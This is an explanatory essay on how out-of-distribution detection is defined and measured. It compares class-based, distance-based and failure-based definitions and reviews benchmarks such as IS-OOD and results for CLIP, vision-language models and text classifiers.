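The wolf is nearer to the training data than the house number, since both are photographs and a wolf is more like a dog. The cartoon aeroplane is farthest because it is unrelated to dogs and is not a photograph. The cartoon dog has no fixed place in this order because its class is nearer than the wolf's but its style is farther away.

Suppose the distance in meaning is 0 for the cartoon dog, 1 for the wolf, and 5 for both the house number and the aeroplane, and that being a cartoon adds $k$ to the total distance. The cartoon dog is then the nearest of the four if $k$ is below 1, second nearest if $k$ is between 1 and 5, and farthest if $k$ is above 5. The images don't determine $k$, so the cartoon dog's rank depends on how much we choose to count style.

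A detector that gives each input one score ranks all inputs on a single scale. Jaziri and colleagues found that three different scores ranked OOD sets similarly for models trained on CIFAR-10. Flipped CIFAR images and images altered to fool a classifier scored closer to the ID data, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored as more novel. The agreement suggests that the detectors are most sensitive to similar differences, but the resulting ranking may be wrong for a user who is mainly worried about attacks.

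### Where does OOD begin?

Even on a single agreed scale, it isn't obvious where "in-distribution" should end. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this problem to the Sorites paradox, about how many grains of sand one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap.

A series of 1,000 images could gradually turn a photograph of a dog, which is ID, into one of a wolf, which is OOD, with no visible difference between neighbours. It seems reasonable to give neighbours the same label, since nobody can tell them apart. Applying this rule 999 times from the dog makes the wolf ID, while applying it backwards from the wolf makes the dog OOD.

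Under the class-based definition, a photograph of a real wolf counts as a wolf, however much the animal looks like a dog. This rule works for most photographs of real animals, but not for the images in the middle of the series, which don't show a real animal, or for a cross between a dog and a wolf. Under a distance-based definition, any threshold gives a sharp line, but similarity alone provides no reason to put it at image 500 instead of image 501.

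The distinction is still useful despite the paradox, because the first image is clearly a dog and the last is clearly a wolf. Long and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how far each test image has shifted instead of arguing over whether it is OOD. Their benchmark, Incremental Shift OOD (IS-OOD), measures semantic and covariate shift separately.

### How IS-OOD measures the two shifts

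For IS-OOD, Long and colleagues look for a transformation of CLIP's features that puts information about what an image shows into the first half of the feature vector and information about its style into the second.

They learn this transformation from text, where it is easy to change one thing at a time. For example, "a photo of a dog" should end up closer to "a sketch of a dog" than to "a photo of a wolf" in the first half, and the reverse in the second half. CLIP gives similar features to images and matching text, so the transformation should also work on images.

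The semantic shift of a test image $x$ is its distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image $z$, using only the first half of the features:

$$D_{sem}(x) = \min_{z} \; \text{dist}(x_{sem}, z_{sem})$$

Covariate shift is the same calculation with the second half. In practice, they use the tenth-nearest image to reduce noise.

They checked the separation by matching ImageNet-1K images to class names. The full CLIP features gave an accuracy of 70.1%, the semantic half 67.5% and the covariate half 7.3%. Most information about the class is therefore in the semantic half, as intended, but the covariate half's accuracy is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The benchmark also depends on which images CLIP represents as similar, just as any measure based on learned features depends on the model that produced them.

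Long and colleagues sorted about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into 64 groups, using eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift. The group with the lowest levels of both contains 472,201 images, while the group with the lowest semantic and highest covariate shift is empty. In ImageNet-21K, images of less familiar things also tend to differ more in style. To fill the gaps, they generated a second collection in 51 styles, with 5,000 images per group.

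### What IS-OOD found

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, using one group at a time as the OOD set. The table shows the average change in AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, with each additional level of shift for five of the detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector measures distance to the closest training images in feature space. GradNorm uses gradients, and RankFeat removes the strongest component of the features before scoring.

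| Detector | Semantic, ImageNet-21K | Covariate, ImageNet-21K | Semantic, generated | Covariate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

On ImageNet-21K, most detectors scored nearly 40 points higher at the highest level of semantic shift than at the lowest. GradNorm and RankFeat improved much less, perhaps because they respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture.

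Covariate shift had a smaller effect, and its direction varied. On ImageNet-21K, more covariate shift made most detectors slightly worse, although the definition in *COOkeD* associates it with easier detection. On the generated images, several detectors improved with more covariate shift. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style makes the object harder to recognise, while an extreme one, such as a paper cut-out, looks OOD in itself. This is plausible, but generated images may also contain traces that a detector can pick up regardless of style, which makes the two collections hard to compare.

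IS-OOD still partly depends on deciding what is OOD, because its experiments compute AUROC by counting each selected group as OOD, including the groups with the least semantic shift. Long and colleagues place marginal cases in these low-shift groups, such as subspecies of known animals. Their examples of misleading labels include "African bush elephant" as an OOD class when "African elephant" is known. A detector that treats these two classes the same gets a lower AUROC, even though it may be right. Part of the 40-point gain could therefore reflect doubtful labels in the low-shift groups instead of better detection in the high-shift groups.

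### Setting a threshold by cost

A user can answer the Sorites problem by choosing a threshold according to the cost of errors, much as Chow's rule does for ambiguous inputs. Suppose accepting an OOD image costs $a$ and flagging an ID image costs $b$. If images with a certain score have a probability $p$ of being OOD, flagging them is cheaper when

$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

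If accepting an OOD image is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag any image with more than a 10% chance of being OOD. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as accepting an OOD image, the threshold rises to 90%.

This assumes that each image is either ID or OOD, and the paradox is a reason to doubt that. A user can instead assign a loss to each level of shift. Suppose a farm camera has to tell dogs from other animals. If letting the classifier answer at shift level $d$ has an expected loss of $d$, and asking the farmer has a loss of 3, the camera should ask from level 4 upwards. Mistakes matter less in a photo album, so an answer there might have an expected loss of $0.1d$ and a question to the user a loss of 0.5. The album should then ask from level 6 upwards.

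Two almost identical images can still fall on opposite sides of such a threshold. This does little harm if the losses from answering and from asking change gradually, because the two are about equal near the threshold. The approach can also handle the cartoon dog, since the user can decide how much a change of style matters for the task.

The threshold provides a rule for when to ask for help. The farm camera and the photo album use different thresholds for the same pictures, so neither threshold is a general boundary between in-distribution and OOD data. The user also needs some evidence of how much more harm errors do as the data shift further from the training data, because a rough guess could put the threshold in the wrong place.

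### Near-OOD scores since 2020

The best-documented near-OOD test uses CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Winkens and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.783 on it in 2020. Fort and colleagues report that another method published that year reached about 0.85, the record before their own work.

In 2021, they raised it to 0.96 with a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They took a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, trained it further on CIFAR-100 and used the Mahalanobis score. A larger model and an ensemble both reached 0.98. They also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 0.96, though they don't claim this is the best people can do.

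Pretraining on a large dataset was not enough by itself. An older type of network pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on its size. Using labels in pretraining also helped. A transformer pretrained without labels reached 0.888, while one pretrained with labels reached 0.931 when it was stopped early so that both had about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100.

It is less clear how new the OOD classes were. As with DINOv2, the pretraining data probably included much of what the OOD set shows, since ImageNet also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds. Fort and colleagues also gave their detector labelled images from each OOD class, which raised AUROC to 0.987 with one image per class and 0.995 with ten. This is an easier task, because the detector has examples of the classes it must detect.

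More recent tests often use the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as ID data. *COOkeD* uses SSB-hard and NINCO (Bitterwolf et al.) as its near-OOD sets. The table gives results from 2025 for a standard ResNet-50 classifier, with and without CLIP.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| SCALE | 0.814 | 0.965 |
| *COOkeD* with a large CLIP model | 0.817 | 0.952 |
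| CombOOD | 0.952 | 0.902 |

CombOOD's near-OOD score is much higher than the others and, unusually, higher than its own far-OOD score. The near-OOD score comes from a public leaderboard, and *COOkeD* couldn't include CombOOD in its additional tests because of problems with CombOOD's implementation. The score needs independent confirmation before it counts as the state of the art.

MSP, like CombOOD, can be an exception to the rule that near-OOD data is harder. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and a small standard classifier, it scored 0.803 on the near-OOD sets and 0.778 on the far-OOD sets. A benchmark's near and far labels are therefore not a reliable guide to which images a given detector will miss.

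The label set also affects AUROC. In one comparison, *COOkeD* tested the same CLIP model and score on the same near-OOD sets, with either 200 or 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID. AUROC was 0.846 with 200 classes and 0.689 with 1,000. A larger label set gives an unfamiliar image more classes to resemble, although the ID test images also changed. The drop from 0.98 on CIFAR to scores near 0.8 on ImageNet therefore doesn't show that detectors have become worse.

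Larger models have brought further gains. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports AUROCs from 0.840 to 0.893 on NINCO for four existing detection scores used with a very large version of CLIP. But even the score with the lowest FPR@95 accepted 49% of the NINCO images as ID, compared with 16% of the iNaturalist plants, a common far-OOD set.

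## Inputs the model gets wrong

The failure-based definition counts an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) whenever the model misclassifies it. Every input from a new class is therefore OOD, because none of the model's labels is correct for it. This definition assumes that a detector's purpose is to protect against harmful answers, as does setting the detector's threshold by the harm that errors cause.

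The reason for focusing on a model's errors is safety. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) study runtime monitors, which discard a network's unsafe predictions while it is in use in systems such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and landing drones. If a drone's network mistakes a road for a field, the people on the road are in danger whether or not the picture resembled the training data. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers adopted OOD detection as a substitute for detecting errors because they assumed that a network is right on inputs like its training data and wrong on all others.

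### Three versions

Guérin and colleagues write $\Omega(x)$ for the correct label of an input $x$ and $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer. The classifier's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

"Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need" defines a perfect monitor as one that accepts every input in $D_f$, the set of inputs the model $f$ gets right, and rejects all others. The paper calls the rejected inputs out-of-model-scope (OMS) and keeps "OOD" for inputs from outside the training distribution.

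Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use the same condition but call the task model-specific OOD detection. They start from the disagreement over whether a detector should reject sketches and other restyled images of known classes. Rejecting all of them while accepting all ordinary images would be correct only if the classifier got every ordinary image right and every restyled one wrong. Accepting all images of both kinds would be correct only if the classifier made no mistakes on either. Real classifiers fall in between, so they want a detector to accept the restyled images that the classifier gets right and reject the others.

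In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that most papers on OOD detection present it as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes, but test whether the detector can predict an "outlier label" that doesn't depend on the classifier. They propose a "failure label" instead, which is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. One of their examples is a classifier that separates apes from bears. If it receives an ape of a breed missing from its training data and answers "ape", the failure label is 0, although testers could disagree about whether the picture is an outlier. A picture of a meerkat or a house number gets a 1 whatever the classifier answers.

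The same detector, such as MSP or the Mahalanobis score, can serve either purpose, and only the labels on the test inputs change.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues asked how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as ID data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of these contained new classes, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the ID test images, and three came from adversarial attacks. They tested each pairing with two network architectures, which made 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect detector by rejecting exactly the images that the benchmark labels OOD.

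In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the simulated detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. All the errors it missed were on ordinary test images. It missed a larger share of errors with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the classifier got right.

In the researchers' tests, a ResNet-34 classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. At these rates, the classifier would make 630 errors on 10,000 original images and 4,480 on 10,000 images at a factor of 3. A detector that rejected all the bright images and none of the originals would catch 88% of the combined errors, but it would also discard 5,520 correct answers.

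These percentages depend heavily on the share of test images that show new classes. Suppose a classifier is right on 94% of images from known classes, and half of 10,000 test images show new classes. A perfect new-class detector catches 5,000 of the 5,300 errors, or 94%. If only 1% of the images show new classes, it catches 100 of 694 errors, or 14%. When new classes are rare, most errors are therefore on known classes, where the detector can't catch them, and the median of just under 93% overstates the share it would catch.

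Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors across the 54 scenarios, and the rankings depended on whether the detectors were scored on catching the model's errors or catching images labelled OOD. One detector, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no clear lead in catching images labelled OOD. For the five detectors that need a threshold, the researchers chose the threshold that best balanced errors caught against false rejections. Finding that threshold requires knowing the correct labels, so these comparisons don't show how well the detectors would do with a threshold chosen in advance.

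The failure-based view also suggests leaving misclassified training images out when fitting a detector. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a detector fitted to all 50,000 learns to treat those 127 as safe. With such images left out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%. In both cases, about 68% of the images it rejected were errors. The gain is small, but it was consistent enough across the scenarios to be statistically significant.

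### How each definition labels the same input

To compare the definitions, it is enough to ask whether an input's class is known or new, whether its style is familiar or unfamiliar, and whether the model's answer is right or wrong. This gives eight combinations, but a model can't be right about a new class, which leaves six. The table uses the classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog".

| Class | Style | Input and answer | Class-based | Distribution-gap | Failure-based |
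|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Familiar | Dog photograph, "dog" | ID | ID | ID |
| Known | Familiar | Dog photograph, "cat" | ID | ID | OOD |
| Known | Unfamiliar | Dog sketch, "dog" | ID | OOD | ID |
| Known | Unfamiliar | Dog sketch, "cat" | ID | OOD | OOD |
| New | Familiar | Wolf photograph, "dog" | OOD | OOD by origin; by distance, it depends on the measure | OOD |
| New | Unfamiliar | Wolf sketch, "dog" | OOD | OOD | OOD |

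Detectors built for the class-based or the distribution-gap definition are supposed to let the misclassified dog photograph through.

Researchers disagree most about the two sketches of dogs. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts both as in-distribution, so a detector that meets its standard will accept both, including the one the model misclassifies.

Guérin and colleagues call their failure-based definition unambiguous. It avoids the question of how bright an image must be before it counts as OOD, but it has the same difficulties with labels as the class-based definition, because someone still has to know the correct label. For the flying fox with oranges in the background, the answer "orange" is right or wrong depending on the labelling rule. Guérin and colleagues themselves ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog still shows a dog.

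### When the model changes

One objection to the failure-based definition is that an input's status can change when only the model has changed. If a classifier misclassifies a sketch but classifies it correctly after retraining, the sketch moves from OOD to ID. Averly and Chao's accuracy figures show how often this can happen. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and several versions of CLIP on four sets of images from known classes. Under the failure-based definition, a model's accuracy on each set is the percentage of images in that set that are ID for the model.

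| Test set | ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 version | CLIP, large transformer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2: newer photographs, gathered in a similar way to ImageNet | 72.4 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch: sketches | 24.1 | 35.5 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-R: other styles, such as cartoons and toys | 36.2 | 60.6 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-A: images chosen because a classifier got them wrong | 0.0 | 22.8 | 70.7 |

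Every image in ImageNet-A is OOD for the ordinary ResNet-50, but about seven in ten are ID for the large version of CLIP. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with the smaller CLIP model moves at least 24% of ImageNet-R from OOD to ID and at least 13% of ImageNetV2 from ID to OOD.

This is the right behavior for a safety monitor, because a monitor that kept rejecting inputs a better model can handle would waste the improvement. Averly and Chao also show what happens without this adjustment. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, MSP accepted 71.6% of ImageNet-R for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 92.3% for the smaller CLIP model. If the goal were to reject every restyled image, detection would seem much worse with CLIP, even though CLIP classified 60.6% of those images correctly. However, MSP also accepted wrong answers from CLIP on at least 31.7% of ImageNet-R.

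Retraining can also make errors harder to detect. Averly and Chao found that detectors generally worked better on more accurate classifiers. But detectors accepted more errors from a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, even though it was more accurate than many of the other models. Someone who replaces a model therefore has to test the detector again, even if the new model is more accurate.

A harder problem is how to compare detectors. Some of them require changes to the classifier's training, so each comes with its own set of errors to find. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a detector could gain by making the classifier worse, provided that the extra errors are easy to spot. Their remedy is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which researchers on selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, had already proposed. To compute it, a tester sorts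 the answers from most to least confident, finds the error rate $r_k$ among the $k$ most confident ones, and averages:

$$\text{AURC} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k$$

A lower AURC is better. Suppose two systems classify the same five photographs. From most to least confident, system A's answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, and system B's are right, right, right, wrong, wrong. B is more confident in every right answer than in either wrong one, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 1, while A's is 0.75. But A makes one error and B makes two. The AURC is $(0+0+0+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{5})/5 = 0.09$ for A and $(0+0+0+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{2}{5})/5 = 0.13$ for B, so A scores better on this measure.

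Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC for detecting errors than a baseline that averages softmax probabilities over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. But the baseline had a more accurate classifier and a better AURC (0.067 against 0.073). Because AURC doesn't show whether a good result comes from the classifier or the detector, Jaeger and colleagues mostly kept the classifier's architecture and training procedure fixed when comparing detectors.

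### Ambiguous pictures and lucky answers

A blurred photograph of a dog can be an ordinary sample from the training distribution, so it seems odd to call it OOD because the model answered "cat". Averly and Chao reply that an error reveals either a limit of the model or a difficulty in the image, and that the user needs to step in either way. This is a good reason to flag the photograph, but using the same flag for both cases combines ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, which Hendrickx and colleagues keep separate. The user may want to take another photograph of the dog, whereas a wolf requires a new class, and they can't tell from a single flag which response is needed.

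Lucky answers cause the opposite problem. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier does no better than guessing on sketches. About half of its answers will be right, so the failure-based definition counts about half the sketches as ID. If the classifier's confidence is unrelated to whether it guessed right, MSP will have an AUROC of 0.5 on the sketches, and the tester will blame the detector for failing to separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. In an extreme case, an untrained network with random parameters and 1,000 classes would classify about one image in 1,000 correctly, and the definition would count those images as ID. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky argue that nothing should be ID for such a network, because it has not learned from any data.

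A detector should judge a kind of input by the model's error rate on it. A single correct answer does no harm, however the model reached it, but a user also wants to know whether to trust the next one. If half the answers on sketches are wrong and a wrong answer is more than twice as bad as a rejection, the detector should reject all sketches, including the ones the model happens to get right.

Another reply is to change the definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its output has been shown to rely on. An input that the network gets right by luck, without those features, is then out of scope. However, a network can detect the right features and still give a wrong answer, so the out-of-scope inputs are no longer exactly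 the ones the model gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), also about landing aircraft by camera, loosens the definition by counting every input on which the model is "acceptably accurate" as in scope. This suits systems that estimate a quantity such as a position, because their estimates are almost never exactly right.

### Collecting new classes

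The failure-based definition is of little use to a biologist looking for unknown species. In the earlier example with 100 images of new classes among 10,000, a perfect failure detector flags 694 images, and 594 of them show known species that the model misidentified. The biologist would have to sort through all 694 to find the 100 that show new species.

Researchers who favour failure detection reply by reporting new classes separately. Averly and Chao give separate results for errors on ordinary images, errors on restyled images and images of new classes. Jaeger and colleagues remove misclassified ID images from the test when they measure performance on new classes, because those errors would make the result harder to interpret. Both methods help testers, but someone must label the new classes first, so the class-based definition is still needed. They also don't help the biologist, whose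 detector has to tell a new species from a misidentified known one without such labels. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore keep new-class detection as a separate goal, for collecting data and for systems that continue to learn.

### A definition of OOD or a different task?

The failure-based definition counts the 127 training images that the ResNet-34 got wrong as OOD, even though the model was trained on them. This makes it hard to defend as a definition of OOD. It doesn't refer to a distribution, and "failure detection" describes it better.

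Test results also suggest that these are different tasks. Averly and Chao found that MSP was generally best at detecting errors on images of known classes, in both familiar and unfamiliar styles, but no method was consistently best on new classes. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, methods from OOD research did best on new classes from a very different source, while scores based on softmax probabilities were best or close to it on ordinary and covariate-shifted images. MSP also leads in failure detection on ImageNet-OOD. These results date from 2022 and 2023, so newer detectors might do well at both tasks.

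Researchers disagree about whether detecting a model's failures should be called OOD detection. Averly and Chao treat failure as the criterion for OOD detection itself, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe this as the modern approach to the field. Guérin and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from failure detection and want monitors judged by the model's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds for monitors, follows them, partly to avoid deciding what is OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* likewise treats out-of-model-scope detection as a refinement with its own target.

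The older definitions are still in use. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues mainly counts new classes as out-of-distribution, and so does Lu's later survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which is organised by task. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) counts any input from a different distribution, whether the shift is semantic or covariate. It credits Averly and Chao with exposing problems in existing methods but objects that they offer no solution, and they did choose not to propose a new detector.

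For Jaeger and colleagues, the choice depends on what the detector is for. If it is meant to catch a classifier's mistakes, they want it tested on those mistakes. They accept an outlier label for problems such as anomaly detection, which may not involve a classifier.

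## Models without a fixed label set

The class-based definition requires a fixed label set, the distribution-gap definition requires known training data, and the failure-based definition requires a correct answer. Many newer models lack at least one of these.

### A list supplied by the user

CLIP has no label set of its own. Its training gave it an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. *COOkeD* sets out how it classifies an image $x$:

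1. The user lists the classes, such as "cat" and "dog", and puts each name into a prompt $p_c$, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. The text encoder $E_T$ turns each prompt into a vector, and the image encoder $E_I$ does the same for the image.
3. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each prompt vector, and multiplies it by a learned constant $\tau$, which is 100 in the usual models.
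4. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\tau \cos(E_I(x),\,E_T(p_c))}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\tau \cos(E_I(x),\,E_T(p_{c'}))}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a wolf has a similarity of 0.20 to the cat prompt and 0.24 to the dog prompt. The logits are 20 and 24, so "dog" gets a probability of 0.98. If the user adds a wolf prompt with a similarity of 0.29, "wolf" gets 0.993 and "dog" drops below 0.01, even though CLIP and the photograph are unchanged.

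Miyai and colleagues define an OOD image for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named. An image of a wolf is OOD for the list "cat, dog" and ID for the list "cat, dog, wolf", whether or not CLIP saw wolves during pretraining, its initial training on a very broad collection of images and captions. Miyai and colleagues reject the older definitions here because CLIP almost certainly did see wolves, so the image falls within its training distribution and CLIP can recognise it.

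This is still the class-based definition, except that the person using the model decides which classes are in-distribution (ID). The breadth of a label remains a problem, but the label's text now gives the detector some information about it. In the earlier dog-and-vehicle classifier, renaming "dog" to "animal" made a cat ID without changing the cat's score. With CLIP, the new name changes the text vector and usually the score.

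Distance from the training data is less useful. OpenAI has not released the data behind the original CLIP, and even if it did, the wolf would probably be close to many training images. A detector can instead measure how well an image matches the user's labels. MCM, a standard baseline, uses MSP with $\tau$ lowered to 1, so that a small lead for one label doesn't give it a probability near 1.

Other detectors add labels for things the user doesn't want. If "wolf" is one of these, "cat" and "dog" together get less than 1% of the probability in the example, and the detector flags the photograph. Fort and colleagues tried this in 2021 with the true names of the OOD classes, which a user would rarely know in advance. NegLabel uses the WordNet words least similar to the user's labels, and EOE generates labels with a language model.

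Some boundaries are hard to put into words. In a dataset of industrial parts that Miyai and colleagues discuss, one defect is a metal nut lying upside down. A detector can recognise this defect only by comparing the nut with a picture of one the right way up.

### Unfamiliar images of listed classes

Pretraining data still affects how well CLIP handles the user's own classes. *COOkeD* uses "zero-shot shift" for ID images that differ from CLIP's pretraining data. One example is a set of satellite images in 19 classes. Every image is ID because its class is on the list, but CLIP classifies only 70.1% of them correctly. A small ResNet-18 trained on such images gets 99.8% right. The shift is inferred from CLIP's low accuracy, as nobody measured how far the images are from its training data.

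To deal with this, *COOkeD* combines three classifiers: an ordinary network trained on the ID images, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features, and CLIP itself, using only the class names. It averages their probabilities for each class, then uses either the MSP or the entropy of the averages as the score.

The order of averaging and taking the maximum matters. Suppose the first two classifiers give the wolf a "dog" probability of 0.95 and 0.90, while CLIP gives it 0.70 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog". The average for "dog" is 0.72, which reflects the disagreement. Averaging each classifier's highest probability instead would give 0.85 and hide the disagreement. That alternative consistently did worst in the researchers' tests.

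The table gives AUROCs for MSP on near-OOD data, with a ResNet-18 and a medium-sized CLIP model. The OOD images for satellite photographs and textures come from classes held out from the same datasets.

| ID data | OOD data | Trained network | Linear classifier on CLIP | CLIP with names only | *COOkeD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.751 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.832 | 0.799 | 0.740 | 0.843 |
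| Satellite images | Other satellite classes | 0.949 | 0.963 | 0.725 | 0.943 |
| Textures | Other textures | 0.715 | 0.807 | 0.596 | 0.777 |

CLIP given only the class names performs close to the trained network on ImageNet-1K but far worse on satellite images. The combination avoids the worst results, though the linear classifier alone does better on the last two datasets.

Extra labels can also make detection worse on unfamiliar images. With the same CLIP model, NegLabel scored higher than MCM on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K (0.732 against 0.689) but lower on satellite images (0.659 against 0.719). This is likely because words chosen for being unlike the listed land types describe other land types poorly.

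### Questions with no correct option

Models that answer questions about images can receive a new label set with every question. Miyai and colleagues' Unsolvable Problem Detection task tests whether such a model declines to answer when the correct answer is missing from the options, the options have nothing to do with the question, or the question does not fit the image. For example, the correct answer is missing when a picture of a wolf comes with the options "cat" and "dog".

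The main measure, dual accuracy, counts a success only if the model answers the ordinary version of a question correctly and declines the unsolvable version. A model that always answers or always declines therefore scores zero. In the 2024 results, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, then leading open models, completely failed to decline. GPT-4V did better but still fell short. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

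### Background and meaning in text

Text classifiers usually have a label set, but style and content are harder to separate in text than in photographs and sketches. Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the label, and background features $\phi_b$, which don't. For a classifier of positive and negative reviews, "best" is semantic, while "film" and "book" are background. Semantic shift changes the distribution of $\phi_s$, and background shift changes the distribution of $\phi_b$, as when book reviews replace film reviews.

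Their definition of semantic shift covers more than new classes. It includes film reviews that people edited slightly to reverse the verdict, even though the classes are still positive and negative. It would usually also cover a change in only the class proportions, as the formula $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$ does.

The split explains why a classifier's confidence misses background shift. If the two kinds of feature are independent, as the researchers assume, Bayes' rule gives

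$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\phi_b)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels. However strange the background, an ideal classifier's confidence doesn't change.

Arora and colleagues compared MSP from a fine-tuned classifier, RoBERTa, with a score from GPT-2, a language model that they fine-tuned on the ID text. A language model gives a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word). Their score for a text of $T$ tokens is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which is the inverse of the measure known as perplexity:

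$$s(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A low value counts as OOD. These are some of the AUROCs from 2021:

| ID text | OOD text | Shift | Language model | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four encyclopedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
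| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |

The better method depended on the kind of shift, with one exception among the 14 pairs. MSP's score of 0.575 isn't necessarily a failure, because the classifier trained on short film reviews was right on 94.4% of the business reviews, slightly more than on its own test set. Under the failure-based definition, nearly all the business reviews are therefore ID, and a detector should accept them.

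The language model had its own weakness with repeated words, which are easy to predict. In one test, the altered texts had "and true is true" added five times, and the model's AUROC fell to 0.196, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. If ten ordinary words each have a probability of 0.1, the text's score is 0.1. Adding 20 repeated words with a probability of 0.9 each raises the score to 0.43, so the padded text looks more typical than the original.

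### Language models that generate text

Arora and colleagues left out texts meant for a different task, reasoning that users normally know what a classifier is for. This assumption is less safe for a model that accepts any text and writes a reply. Such a model has no list of classes for an input to fall outside, and its training data may be secret.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of OOD for these models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the older definition, inputs that differ from the training distribution, and Tamang and colleagues likewise apply the term "covariate shift" to unfamiliar vocabulary and styles. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), however, argues that training on web-scale text has blurred the boundary between ID and OOD. According to *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM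 Performance* (2026), part of the difficulty is that natural language has no obvious distribution to compare with.

*AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news that receives a recipe. If such a summariser is built on a general language model, different reference points give different verdicts:

| Input and result | Unlike the pretraining text? | Outside the task? | Bad output? |
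|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, summarised well | No | Yes | No |
| News with a typo in every word, summarised badly | Probably | No | Yes |
| Ordinary news, with an invented fact in the summary | No | No | Yes |

The last column gives the failure-based definition, which works best where a person can check the output. Even then, a summary has many acceptable versions and can be partly wrong, so someone has to decide how bad it must be to count as a failure.

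Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose to name the stage of training. Developers usually pretrain a language model on broad text, then train it on instructions with good responses, and then adjust it to people's preferences. If stage $k$ has the data distribution $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$, an input $x$ is OOD for that stage when it is unlikely under $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$ in some stated sense, for example when

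$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x) < \gamma_k$$

for a threshold $\gamma_k$. It is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for any stage that matters to the task. A coding request in an odd format may be ID for pretraining but OOD for instruction training. The model then has the knowledge it needs but may not follow the request, so giving it more facts would not help.

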